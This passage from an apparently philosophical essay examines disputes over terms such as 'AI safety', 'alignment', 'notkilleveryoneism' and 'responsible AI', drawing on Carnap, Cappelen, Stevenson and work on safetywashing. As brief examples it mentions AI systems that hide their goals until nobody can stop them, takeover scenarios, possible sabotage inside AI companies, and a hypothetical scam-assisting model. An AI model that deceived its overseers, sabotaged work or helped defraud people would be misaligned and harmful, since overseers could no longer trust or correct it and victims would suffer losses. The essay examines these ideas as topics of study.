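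Another problem with the Catastrophic Conception is that it requires researchers who work on today's models to argue that their results will carry over to future ones. Two teams could run similar experiments, but only the team that already believed in the Catastrophic Conception would be likely to make that argument, so only its paper would count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that companies could use talk of distant dangers to resist regulation now.

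The argument about explanation is strong against anyone who says that AI safety is only about catastrophe. The practical argument is weaker. The Safe Scenario prevents more harm almost by definition, because its community ranks projects by how much harm they prevent. But the Safety Conception only determines which projects belong to the field, and doesn't make anyone rank them well. A community could adopt it and then fund whatever was fashionable. Another could concentrate on catastrophic risk and prevent more harm, because its members understood one problem thoroughly.

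### Replies from the other two sides

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that their proposal would take attention away from catastrophic risk. They answer that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. If that work is the best way to reduce harm, it will still come first, though they suspect it isn't.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate field for existential risk, whatever its name, but their own paper gives people who work on extinction risk a reason to want one. They say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. If so, funders who try to choose the best projects will tend to choose the ones whose value they can see, and research on systems nobody has built yet will do badly even if it matters most. A separate field would protect such research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss this argument.

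She can also dispute the purposes. If "AI safety" exists to reduce all the harm AI causes, the broad conception is probably best. If it exists to bring together people trying to prevent human extinction, the Catastrophic Conception is better. The method requires reformers to identify a concept's purpose, but gives no guidance for cases where people want the word for different purposes. The disagreement about priorities also depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, which a definition can't settle.

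Safety engineers have a different complaint. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, objects that AI researchers have adopted engineers' words without their meanings, particularly by equating safety with alignment. To an engineer, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy its makers' intentions, and she argues that value alignment is just a requirement of this kind. Safety means preventing harm even when the system does exactly what its makers intended.

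Her example is a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane for its next turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross into another lane if this would force a road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that cut off other drivers before every turn would meet the system requirement and still be dangerous. The telephone-scam model is an extreme case because the operator's intention is itself the danger. Khlaaf adds that a system built with good intentions still needs a risk assessment, so alignment isn't even a subset of safety.

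Khlaaf's position differs somewhat from the Engineering Conception. She is concerned with what people may claim about a system, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini are concerned with which research belongs to a field. A philosophical paper about whether AI systems would seek power can belong to AI safety research without showing that any system is safe. Khlaaf's methods also cover some social harms, since she lists biased output from a language model as a hazard of critical severity. She doesn't want to apply every engineering method to AI, since some assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas AI systems go wrong because of how people designed them.

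Her warning still matters to anyone who adopts the Safety Conception. She says misusing the vocabulary of safety can give people a false sense of safety. If any project that aims to reduce harm counts as "AI safety", a company can truthfully say it does a lot of AI safety work without having shown that its product is acceptably safe.

### Scoring the narrow definition of "aligned"

Carnap's criteria can also be used to judge Christiano's definition, on which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Carnap's method requires first choosing which use of "aligned" to improve. The fairest choice is the use closest to Christiano's concerns, in which researchers ask whether a powerful AI system would turn against the people who run it. The scores below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move some of them up or down a grade.

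| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Similarity** | Fair | It gives the expected answer about a system that secretly works against its operator, but a surprising one about the scam model |
| **Exactness** | Fair | It rules out several readings of "aligned" but leaves "trying", "wants" and "operator" vague |
| **Fruitfulness** | Promising | It supports some useful general claims, but nobody has found laws that use it |
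| **Simplicity** | High | It fits in one short sentence |
| **Topic continuity** | Depends on who is asking | It suits researchers who fear betrayal better than officials who want to know whether to trust a product |

The narrow definition matches the older usage on the cases that worried these researchers most. Under both, a system that hides its real goal until nobody can stop it is misaligned, and a capable, willing assistant is aligned. The narrow definition differs from common usage on the scam and flight-booking models. Carnap would allow this if the gains were large enough, as they were when biologists stopped counting whales as fish.

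Carnap was sympathetic to the philosopher Arne Naess's view that, roughly, one expression is more exact than another if it leaves fewer interpretations open. By that standard, the narrow definition is an improvement, because "aligned" can no longer mean that a system succeeds or that it does good. But it isn't obvious who the operator is when one company builds a chatbot, another business offers it to customers, and a customer types the questions. "Wants" is unclear too, because a smoker who asks an AI system to order cigarettes may also want to quit smoking. The definition also leaves open why the system is trying, so it covers both a system that shares its operator's goals and one that helps only as long as it gets something in return.

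The definition is fruitful because it supports general claims, such as Christiano's that knowing more doesn't make an assistant more aligned. It also suggests that making a system more capable is good for the operator if the system is aligned and dangerous if it isn't. These generalisations are helpful, but they aren't quantitative like the ideal gas law, and no instrument measures what an AI system is trying to do as a thermometer measures temperature. Evan Hubinger's claims about which kinds of alignment guarantee which others are closer to theorems, but he defined "intent alignment" differently.

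The mixed score on similarity matters more for some aims than for others. Jonah Schupbach, whose account Pinder discusses, says people who want a concept for science should put fruitfulness first, while those who want to clarify an existing concept should put similarity first. The narrow definition works better as a research tool than as an account of what people already meant.

### The questions the narrow definition drops

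Topic continuity is a harder test, because the older, vaguer word let people ask several questions that the narrow one doesn't.

One question the narrow definition leaves out is about competence. People who asked whether a system was aligned often also wanted to know whether using it would turn out well. As the flight-booking model shows, they now have to ask that separately.

Another question is whose values should count when an AI system's owner, its user and the public want different things. This is a serious political question, but the narrow definition of alignment settles it by naming the operator, and nobody has argued for that choice.

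The third is about harm that the operator intends. Many people would say the scam model should have refused. The definition is compatible with this, but under it, refusing would have made the model less aligned, which is an awkward thing to say about the better behaviour.

Carnap's defence against Strawson, that the old problem was only a confusion, doesn't work here. All three questions make sense without the word "aligned", and people have reasons to care about the answers. A defender of the narrow definition has a better reply: it was meant to separate these questions from the problem of a system's motives, and people can pursue the questions under other names. Carnap similarly split "confirm" into two senses, but he defined and kept both. Someone who redefines the bare word "aligned" uses it for one of the questions and leaves people to find new words for the others. "Intent alignment"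 is closer to what Carnap did, because the qualifier leaves room for other kinds of alignment.

If the function of "aligned" was to identify systems that won't turn on the people running them, the narrow definition keeps the subject the same. The definition changes the subject if the word's function was to tell outsiders whether a system deserves their trust, because the scam model counts as aligned under it. Cappelen's looser view gives a similar result. Researchers on the same forum could argue about Christiano's definition and still think they were discussing alignment, but the definition may change the subject for someone with other interests, such as an official deciding whether to trust a company's model.

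The Safety Conception keeps all three questions within the field wherever harm is at stake, but it depends on the word "harm", which is less exact than "trying". Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety research, as they define it, largely takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that people can tell when it has happened. Research that challenges those assumptions often falls outside their definition.

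### From a definition to its adoption

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safety Conception ought to be the operative concept among researchers and policymakers. They want research on social harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same journals as research on catastrophic ones. They think AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders should be open to projects that never mention catastrophe. They describe in some detail a field that has adopted their definition, but they don't say how the field would adopt it.

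They expect many readers to find these suggestions obviously sensible and count this in the proposal's favour, but their own evidence makes it less reassuring. If researchers already profess the broad definition and don't act on it, persuading more of them won't change much. The operative concept depends on what funders, employers and conference organisers do, and some of them may have good reasons to prefer a narrower field. For example, a foundation set up to prevent human extinction could accept the whole argument and still spend its money on preventing extinction.

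Astronomers had an assembly that could vote on the meaning of "planet", and AI safety has no such body. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical suggestions may do more than their argument to get their definition adopted. A single conference could accept papers on bias and on AI takeover without waiting for everyone to agree on a definition, and students who attended every year would learn to call both topics AI safety.

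## The view that a spoiled word should be given up for a new one

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to repair "AI safety" and go on using it. Other people think the term has too many users for anyone to repair. A new term has no users yet, so its inventor doesn't have to talk anyone out of an older sense. She can also choose one that people are unlikely to misread even if they haven't seen the definition.

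### Cappelen's case for giving up words

Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone can control what words mean, but he thinks people can stop using them. In *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), he argues that people should give up the words "democracy" and "democratic" in most contexts. He thinks the words are defective, and that people who care about how groups make decisions could ask better questions without them. One of his models is Oscar Wilde, who was asked in court whether he thought a story was blasphemous and eventually answered that "blasphemous" was not a word of his.

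Cappelen gives four kinds of reason for abandoning a word and thinks the case is strongest when all of them apply. One is a mismatch between what a word applies to and what its users, on reflection, want to talk about. Astronomers once used "Vulcan" for a planet they thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and lost interest in the name after learning that no such planet existed. A word can also apply to too much. "AI safety" is too broad for someone who wants to talk only about extinction, since many people also apply it to biased hiring software. Cappelen suggests telling speakers what a word applies to and asking whether that is what they want to talk about. He admits that such arguments are usually inconclusive, because philosophers have no agreed way to find out what a word applies to. This is especially difficult with "aligned", since nobody could tell speakers what it applies to without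 taking a side on its meaning.

Another reason to give up a word is that it causes verbal disputes, in which people think they disagree but are only using the word differently. Cappelen borrows a test from David Chalmers, in which people stop using the word and see whether they can still state a disagreement. Without the word "aligned", two researchers could no longer argue about whether the telephone-scam model is aligned, but they might still disagree about whether its developers should have made it refuse, which is a better thing to argue about. Cappelen thinks the case against a word is very strong when theorists keep defining it in different ways and then forget that they have, because the old texts will go on misleading readers.

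Some words, such as slurs, do harm even when their meaning is clear enough. Political labels can also be loaded. Supporters of legal abortion avoid calling their opponents "pro-life" because the phrase makes their own side sound as if it were against life.

Cappelen's remaining reason is that people can do better, often with words they already have. Josh Habgood-Coote, who wants philosophers and journalists to give up "fake news", points out that they can talk about lies, propaganda and unreliable reports instead. Similarly, someone who gives up "aligned" can say that a model does what its operator asks, or that it won't help with fraud.

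Cappelen distinguishes abandoning a word from replacing it. Doctors once explained illness by four bodily fluids, the humors. When they gave up the theory, they stopped asking which combination of humors caused diarrhoea but kept asking what caused it. Researchers could likewise drop "alignment" and still ask whether an AI system would turn against the people who run it.

Abandonment also avoids much of the implementation problem. Cappelen can stop saying "intuition" today, but he can't decide today what the word will mean. Getting everyone else to stop is about as hard as changing any other social habit. People can argue or express disapproval, and governments can pass laws, such as the French law that regulates English expressions in public documents and schools.

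Cappelen advises people who are trying to change the meaning of a word they find very objectionable to avoid the word in the meantime. This advice fits badly with Steffen Koch's view that groups change meanings through long use. On his view, researchers who wanted "aligned" to mean something narrower would lose their only means of changing its meaning if they stopped using the word.

The usual objection to Cappelen is that his argument for giving up "democracy" may also apply to "justice" and "freedom". He answers that each case depends on its details, and that anyone who has a better word should use it. Others doubt the individual arguments. Denis Kazankov thinks a mismatch justifies giving up a word only under fairly demanding conditions, and he defends "democracy" against Cappelen. *Keep using "democracy" in political theory* (2025) makes the case for keeping the word in that field.

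The AI terms should be easier to give up than "democracy", because hardly anyone used them before the mid-2010s. Several people have tried.

### Why Soares avoids "safety"

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI explained why he dislikes being called an AI safety researcher. He thinks the word "safety" treats part of the problem as the whole. Some people take it to mean that the field will have succeeded once somebody builds a safe but useless AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Others take it to mean never taking a risk, even when the benefits clearly outweigh it.

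Soares considers it easy to build a harmless AI system, since none that existed when he wrote could destroy the world. He wants a system that won't kill everyone but is powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else might build one that would. After that, he wants humanity to eventually build superintelligent systems and use them to make the long-term future go very well. He thinks researchers should drop the label "AI safety" if it leads them to work on the easy problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related complaint in 2015, observing that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down.

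Soares still had to define "safe", and he followed Yudkowsky in calling an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks anyone who could get the chance down to 50 per cent could probably get it much lower without great difficulty. But few people outside the field would call a 50 per cent risk of a billion deaths safe. An official who heard the word from Soares without the definition would be badly misled, so he has good reason to avoid it in public.

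One reader disagreed with Soares and described safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring a system and deciding how to deploy it. The reader didn't think a single system that refrains from destroying the world would amount to safety. On that view, the word "safety" is fine, and Soares has a different plan.

Soares himself preferred "alignment", but he wrote that it too was slowly losing its meaning and that he might soon need another word.

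### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Yudkowsky began to promote "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, meaning the project of making sure that AI doesn't kill everyone. He intended it to replace both "AI safety" and "AI alignment". According to a participant in a forum discussion, Yudkowsky thought that "AI safety" had come to mean "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Someone else replied that he was wrong, and that people usually called those topics AI ethics.

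The word "notkilleveryoneism" excludes some researchers whom "alignment" includes. A researcher who makes chatbots more polite can say she works on alignment, but she could hardly say she works on notkilleveryoneism.

In March 2023, a post on MIRI's website opened by introducing a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" that its author thought people largely overlooked. The old word in brackets suggests that the author didn't expect every reader, even on that site, to understand the new word alone. The same year, a participant in a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum said he had no good short phrase for technical work on preventing extinction, and that he would want to rename the forum after one if it existed. His placeholder was "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum", but the forum has not been renamed.

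The word "notkilleveryoneism" seems to have stayed within this community, and not everyone there uses it. One researcher, while defending his own claims about extinction risk, remarked that he didn't use the term. The discussion of Yudkowsky's reasons began with a post against the label "doomer", which outsiders apply to people who expect AI to end badly. The post was looking for a better name, but a critic pointed out that it didn't even mention "notkilleveryoneism". He complained that Yudkowsky had led a campaign against the old names without supplying a usable new one, leaving the movement with no name its members endorsed. If the critic wrote "AI safety", people told him that it now referred to a different group, and if he wrote "doomer", they told him that he was rude. He decided to use "doomer" anyway, but offered to switch if the movement agreed on a name.

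The community didn't agree on a new word there. The post suggested "AI pessimist", but a reader objected that this would include critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are very pessimistic about AI but scathing about predictions of doom. Another writer had looked for an alternative and ended up with "AI prepper". Some people at the funder Open Philanthropy had been saying "doomer" without meaning it as an insult, but that word wasn't clear either. When the post's writer asked people at a party what it meant, they gave several answers.

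This is a problem for Cappelen's claim that giving up a word is easy. Yudkowsky could stop saying "AI safety" whenever he liked, but a movement's name is mostly for other people, who need something to call it. When the members gave up their name, their critics supplied one.

### The death toll in the name

Some people who fear an AI takeover object to the term "notkilleveryoneism" because they don't expect a takeover to kill everyone. One researcher put the chance that it would kill everyone below 50 per cent, although he thought there was a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. He thinks an AI system that had taken control might care about people at least slightly, just as humans who came across aliens probably wouldn't kill them all. It might also gain from a bargain in which it spared people.

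He compared the word to describing efforts to keep Vladimir Putin from gaining power as "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". Anyone who used that label would have to admit, if asked, that they did not expect Putin to kill everybody in the United States. They would then have to explain that they feared a war with perhaps ten million deaths and bad people holding power for a long time. The researcher also complained that Soares and Yudkowsky talk about everyone dying but admit under questioning that it might not happen. Yudkowsky, for example, has mentioned the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

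A defender could say that "notkilleveryoneism" describes a minimum standard rather than a forecast. This fits a passage by Yudkowsky, quoted by Soares, which says that if there are any survivors, you solved alignment. But it doesn't fit the definition of "safe" that Soares gives in the same post. An AI system that killed seven billion people and left the rest alone would satisfy notkilleveryoneism taken literally, but it would be a catastrophe by Soares's standard.

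Because the word is hard to misread, people will attribute to its users a belief that many of them don't hold. "Existential" has the opposite fault, since a newcomer can't tell from the word that it covers futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control.

### Other replacements

"AI existential safety" is the most respectable of the new names. The 2023 exchange in which Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued about the history of "alignment" began with a post whose author wanted people to use "AI alignment" only for intent alignment, and "existential safety" for the larger aim of preventing extinction. With both terms, people can ask how much alignment contributes to that aim. He thought that a moderate improvement in alignment might mainly make people want more AI. He also thought that even perfect alignment wouldn't be enough, because if everybody woke up tomorrow a million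 times smarter, the world might end by noon. Laws and international agreements could also reduce the risk. These points are hard to state if "alignment" means preventing extinction.

The weakness of "AI existential safety" is its length. One participant noted that people easily shorten it to "AI safety", which he thought often meant self-driving cars. In his own community, "safety" also referred to preventing harassment.

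"AGI safety" adds one letter to "AI safety" to exclude self-driving cars, and another forum participant thought it might be the least bad option. One researcher who uses the term accepts the odd consequence that if an evil person deliberately used an AGI to kill everyone, this would still count as successful AGI safety, provided that the system did what its user intended. He compares it to "nuclear weapons safety", which covers accidents but not an authorised launch. The term's scope also depends on what people mean by "AGI". One critic of the word "alignment" had already called ChatGPT an AGI, though not a human-level one, and if that usage spread, "AGI safety" would include whether chatbots are polite.

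A writer who posts as Roko complained that "AI alignment" was overloaded and proposed two new terms, "aimability" and "goalcraft". *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* defines aimability as creating AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. Goalcraft is choosing goals for AI systems that we think would lead to the best outcomes. Roko says that when he ran Twitter polls on which of these "alignment" meant, the answers were fairly evenly split. He compares this to putting engine designers and the programmers of navigation systems in one field called "Gud Car Studies", although a person can design a good engine without knowing where anybody wants to drive.

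Roko fears that without a name for goalcraft, people won't notice that hardly anyone is working on it. Nearly all technical work on alignment is about aimability, where a researcher can quickly improve some measurement and publish a paper.

Roko's terms describe the telephone-scam model well, since its aimability is excellent and its goal is bad. But his definition of aimability, like Christiano's of alignment, doesn't settle whose intention counts when the developer forbids fraud and the user asks for it. Roko also presented goalcraft as a way to keep AI ethicists and people who want to accelerate AI from choosing the goals, which gave both groups a reason to avoid the word. When he posted the proposal on a second forum, it received two comments, one of which suggested a different pair of terms, "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment.

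| New term | What its supporters wanted it to do | Who took it up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI existential safety** | Separate extinction from ordinary harms | Researchers who work on extinction risk | People shorten it to "AI safety" |
| **AGI safety** | Exclude today's weaker systems | Some researchers in the same community | Depends on what counts as AGI |
| **AI notkilleveryoneism** | Make the aim impossible to mistake | Yudkowsky, MIRI and some of their readers | Suggests a death toll that many users don't expect |
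| **Aimability and goalcraft** | Separate obedience from good goals | Hardly anyone | Leaves open whose intentions count |

### Does every successful word get watered down?

In the 2023 exchange, one participant doubted that any new word would help. He wrote that people who want a mainstream word that reliably means catastrophic risk have to make that idea mainstream. Until then, he expected any such word either to be watered down for some time or not to become mainstream. His example was industry researchers who already used "alignment" to mean making a model more knowledgeable. The exchange also included the worry that people would soon apply "catastrophic risk" to accidents that kill a few dozen people.

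The record so far fits his prediction. "AI alignment" was itself a replacement for a spoiled word. In an excerpt from *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the questioner explains that "AI safety" had come to include ethical and security concerns, and that "alignment" was supposed to refer specifically to existential risk. The questioner had heard this preference only from people in the rationality community, an online network interested in better reasoning where many people worry about AI, and wondered whether anyone else shared it. "Alignment" kept this narrow meaning while only that network used it that way, but lost it after the makers of chat models adopted the word. "Notkilleveryoneism" has kept its meaning but remained obscure.

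The history of the term "AI safety" also supports the prediction that dilution lasts only "for some time". In *Alignment and safety, part one*, David Krueger says that people are again using the term as shorthand for existential safety. He adds that it covers other concerns too, as the index of the International AI Safety Report shows. The recovery is therefore incomplete, and the evidence for it here is one person's impression.

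These are only a handful of words from one community, and the prediction is hard to refute because it allows both for words that spread and for words that don't. A word that officials and journalists use widely and that has always reliably meant mass death would be evidence against it. "Extinction" may be the best candidate, since people knew what it meant before anyone applied it to AI. But it keeps that meaning by excluding futures in which people survive without any power, so it covers less than "existential risk" does.

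The prediction also suggests that words lose their meaning because they spread. But "AI safety" and "alignment" also seem to have spread partly because their meanings were loose enough to suit people who weren't thinking about extinction. If everyone had insisted on the original senses, fewer people would have had a reason to use them.

### Why some names spread

A silly tone probably hurts a word, but the word can still last. "FOOM" is a comic-book name for the idea that an AI system might improve itself extremely fast. The earliest use that one person in the debate could find was from 2008, and people were still arguing about it long afterwards. *Anti-'FOOM' (stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing)* objects to such names. A commenter there replied that "woke" was a bit silly too, but that its opponents had still built an international coalition around it.

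"Woke" has the advantage of being short. "Notkilleveryoneism" is so long that even people who understand the idea get the word wrong, writing "notkilleverybodyism" or "AIdontkilleveryoneism" instead. It also has no related verb or adjective, whereas researchers can align a model, call it misaligned, or join an alignment team. "Aimable" at least gives them an adjective, though a listener may hear "amiable".

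Sponsors seem to matter more than any of this. "Alignment" had MIRI and Stuart Russell behind it at the start, then a forum, a newsletter, a popular book and a team at OpenAI. A government can back a new word by renaming an institute, as Britain's did when it changed "safety" to "security". Yudkowsky had a large following but only one organisation, and Roko had only his posts. "AGI safety" and "existential safety" fall in between, because researchers can use them in a job title or a grant application without embarrassment.

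Sponsors prefer words that make them look good. A company that calls its model "aligned" praises the model without promising anything very definite. It would gain nothing by advertising the model's "notkilleveryoneism", because the word would make customers wonder whether the model was dangerous.

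## The view that redefinition is a form of persuasion

Words such as "aligned," "safe" and "responsible" express approval. People therefore have a reason to fight over their definitions, because changing what such a word describes may also change what other people approve of. On this view, a redefinition is an attempt to persuade, even when its proposer presents it as a clarification.

### Stevenson on "culture"

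The American philosopher Charles Stevenson named the practice in a 1938 essay, "Persuasive Definitions". Oya (2021) explains in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson* that Stevenson distinguished a word's conceptual meaning, which leads people to form beliefs, from its emotive meaning, which is its tendency to arouse feelings in those who use or hear it. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new conceptual meaning but leaves its emotive meaning largely unchanged. The speaker uses it, consciously or not, to change what people favour.

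Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" at first meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. One member valued reading and the arts only when they developed a person's imaginative sensitivity, and he thought they often didn't. He would admit that somebody was widely read, but then ask what this had to do with culture, since the real meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity. Nobody had used the word in quite that sense before. Stevenson explains why it worked:

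1. People had praised wide reading so regularly that "culture" itself came to sound like praise.
2. They began to use the word as a compliment for people who had only some of the original qualities, so what it described became vaguer.
3. The reformer announced a new description. Because the old one was vague, his listeners hardly noticed the change.
4. They still felt approval when they heard the word, so they now admired imaginative people more and well-read people less.

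Stevenson thought that the words "real" and "true" are often signs of a persuasive definition. He quoted a character in an Aldous Huxley novel who mocks brewers for praising "true temperance", which means a bottle of claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner. But he didn't think such definitions were trivial. Some nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was not a poet were using "poet" in a very narrow sense, and they encouraged people to ignore him.

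Stevenson also held that moral judgements express approval or disapproval and don't describe facts. Oya points out that one can accept Stevenson's account of persuasive definitions without accepting this theory. The account requires only that the approval attached to a word can remain when what the word describes changes.

"AI safety" seems to have gone through similar steps. "Safety" was already a word of praise, and researchers had chosen it partly for its breadth. In November 2023, around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that policymakers must deal with threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, calls this smart politics because it united people who fear extinction and people who campaign against present harms under one popular word.

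Chen, who is policy director at the research organisation Data & Society, still advises the campaigners to resist that word. He cites a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. To protect Black Americans from white mobs, the Truman administration promoted a "right to safety", which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence seem legitimate, and that reformers ended up arguing about police procedure. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly turn campaigns against surveillance and the loss of workers' power into arguments about audits and reporting. This is an analogy, not a case where it has already happened, but he identifies a real risk that people who borrow a popular word will also have to accept the view of the problem that comes with it.

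### Open and hidden persuasion

Stevenson objected to persuasion that passes itself off as logical analysis, not to persuasion in general. He also allowed that some definitions aren't persuasive in his sense, because they mainly draw a distinction and the speaker doesn't claim that it is the only legitimate one. Such a speaker might say that she doesn't care which word people use as long as they make her distinction.

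Paul Christiano came close to saying this about "alignment" in 2018, yet Wei Dai still felt the word implied Christiano's priorities. Stevenson's account allows for this, since he thought singling something out in a definition tends to make people more interested in it. A speaker can therefore have some persuasive effect without wanting to persuade, especially if the word is the name of the whole field.

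Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, looks for a way to tell legitimate persuasive definitions from illegitimate ones. He thinks this matters because an accusation of persuasive definition is much easier to make than to rebut. One of his acceptable examples is a remark attributed to Gandhi, that victory means the defeated do not hate the victor. He also excuses the slogans "pro-choice" and "pro-life" as efficient public relations, since neither is likely to mislead anybody.

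The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed that a persuasive definition is legitimate if it has some theory behind it and only settles borderline cases. Aberdein objects that the theory itself can create the borderline cases. Someone who invents a strange new definition of "planet" makes it debatable what counts as a planet, so almost any definition would pass Burgess-Jackson's test.

Aberdein compares a persuasive definition to a promissory note, because the speaker owes the listener an argument for it. His own test is that the speaker must make clear which theory the definition comes from, and the listener must be able to recognise the definition for what it is, even if he rejects it. If an important conclusion depends on the definition, the speaker should also explain why the new sense belongs to the disputed word rather than a newly coined one.

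By this standard, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of "AI safety" is legitimate persuasion, since they say what they want the term to mean and argue for it at length. Christiano was also open about what he meant by "aligned", but he gave less of an argument for using that word for his property, and the term "intent alignment" removed the difficulty. Aberdein adds that a definition can be legitimate on some occasions and illegitimate on others. For example, a definition of "aligned" may be fair in a paper that states it but misleading in an advertisement that doesn't.

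### "Glosslighting"

A speaker can also benefit from a word's ordinary meaning without asking anyone to accept a new one. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". The speaker uses a familiar word that also has a narrow technical definition. The public hears the familiar meaning, and if anyone objects, the speaker can say she meant only the technical one.

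Stevenson's reformer wants the old description of "culture" to disappear, whereas glosslighting depends on the old meaning surviving, because the old meaning is what impresses people. LaCroix and colleagues similarly contrast glosslighting with Carnap's explication, and say that glosslighting exploits the old concept and its replacement at the same time.

One of their examples is "chain of thought", a method of getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", the paper that introduced the method, leaves open whether the model is actually "reasoning", but its title uses the word without quotation marks.

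LaCroix and colleagues argue that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values. In practice, developers usually use narrower substitutes, such as a model of which answers people prefer. This lets them hint at an ethical assurance while committing only to particular techniques and test scores. LaCroix and colleagues add that developers of older kinds of AI would have treated unintended behaviour as a bug, whereas "misaligned" makes the same sort of failure sound like a conflict of values.

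The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a related complaint about chat models. Developers have people or another AI system choose the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers, then train the model to give answers of the preferred kind. The essay compares this to a focus group and says that much alignment work turns into product development in disguise. It also points out that under some of the principles used to train Claude, Anthropic's chat model, the preferred answer was the one that "implies" that the system wants only what is good for humanity, which a model could do by sounding well-intentioned.

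The essay accepts that most people at these companies are sincere. It describes the chat models of 2023, and companies now also use "alignment" for work that is closer to the original worry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises "systematic alignment assessments" of Claude's behaviour and propensities, and counts evidence that a model isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage people as part of the case that the model is safe. This is an improvement, but it leaves "alignment" with two meanings inside one company, so a listener can easily mistake progress on one for progress on the other.

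### Innocent and strategic ambiguity

Many words have several related meanings, and LaCroix and colleagues don't object to this in general. They call the ordinary cases innocent polysemy. A chemist and a cook can both talk about "salt" without misleading anyone. It is harder to say when ambiguity becomes strategic, and they give two answers. They first say that a speaker uses polysemy strategically if she intends to convey different senses to different audiences, or to convey one that she can later deny. Later they say that she need not consciously intend to deceive, and they judge instead by the word's foreseeable effect on a mixed audience and the incentives that reward people for using it.

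The second answer is more useful. It doesn't require anyone to guess at motives, and it covers cases such as the drift of "alignment" after GPT-3, which nobody seems to have planned. LaCroix and colleagues think researchers are responsible for misleading the public when the effect is foreseeable, serious and avoidable, and that quotation marks or a footnote are not enough to remove that responsibility. They recommend literal, technical language. They recall that in the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott told programmers to name part of a program something like "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", and then see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

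This test's weakness is that it depends on what audiences infer. LaCroix and colleagues say that non-experts are virtually certain to take such words in a human sense, and they illustrate this with headlines, but they don't test how people understand "aligned". The argument is most convincing for "hallucination" and "reasoning", because people already use those words about minds. In everyday English, "aligned" is as likely to describe a car's wheels, so it isn't obvious how much moral reassurance the word alone gives people outside the field, though a survey could measure this.

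"Glosslighting" is open to a milder version of the same complaint. The word evokes people's disapproval of gaslighting, although LaCroix and colleagues say that deliberate glosslighting is very unlikely to come from the same psychological processes. A reader who remembers the word but forgets that remark will probably think of manipulators. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but it shows that it is hard to criticise loaded words without using one.

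### Safetywashing

Scores can carry approval, just as words can. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models on benchmarks (standard tests) of safety and of general ability. On many of the safety benchmarks, models that were more capable in general also scored higher. A company could therefore do what Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing" by training a more capable model and reporting its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, without having done any separate work on it.

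The paper "Safetywashing" proposed that, in machine learning, AI safety should mean research goals that can be separated empirically from general improvements in capability. This is a persuasive definition, since much existing research would lose a label that carries approval, but the paper argued for it openly and with data. Its drawback is that it excludes safety improvements that come from greater general ability, such as when a model becomes safer to rely on because it stops booking flights for the wrong day. The definition is better suited to deciding which research needs special funding than to telling a customer whether a product is safe.

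### The case for "responsible AI"

Some people would rather promote a different term than redefine an existing one. In February 2025, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist well known for teaching machine learning, argued in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* that people should talk about "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety". Ng (2025) says he cares about the wording because language shapes thought. He thinks "AI safety" wrongly suggests that the technology itself can be safe or unsafe. He compares AI to laptops, arguing that nobody worries about "laptop safety" because whether a laptop does harm depends on what people do with it. He wants to stop harmful uses of AI, such as fake pornographic images of real people, and says the word "responsible" reminds people that avoiding such uses is their job.

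Ng accepts that some things are unsafe because of how people built them. An unsafe aeroplane is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. His argument therefore depends on whether AI systems are more like laptops or aeroplanes. In some ways they are like aeroplanes, because some of their problems don't come only from how people choose to use them. The flight-booking model picks the wrong day even though its user gave clear instructions and wanted nothing harmful. Anthropic's policy addresses the risk that systems might carry out sabotage inside an AI company, possibly without anyone having meant them to.

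Changing the term would also shift responsibility. "AI safety" directs attention to the companies that train the underlying models, while "responsible AI", as Ng explains it, directs attention to the people who build and use applications. Ng is frank about the policy he hopes will follow. He thinks the 2023 safety summit slowed down AI development in Europe without making anyone safer, and that talking about responsible use would speed up AI's benefits. He therefore meets Aberdein's demand for openness, but he relies on the laptop comparison for much of what an argument about the models should establish.

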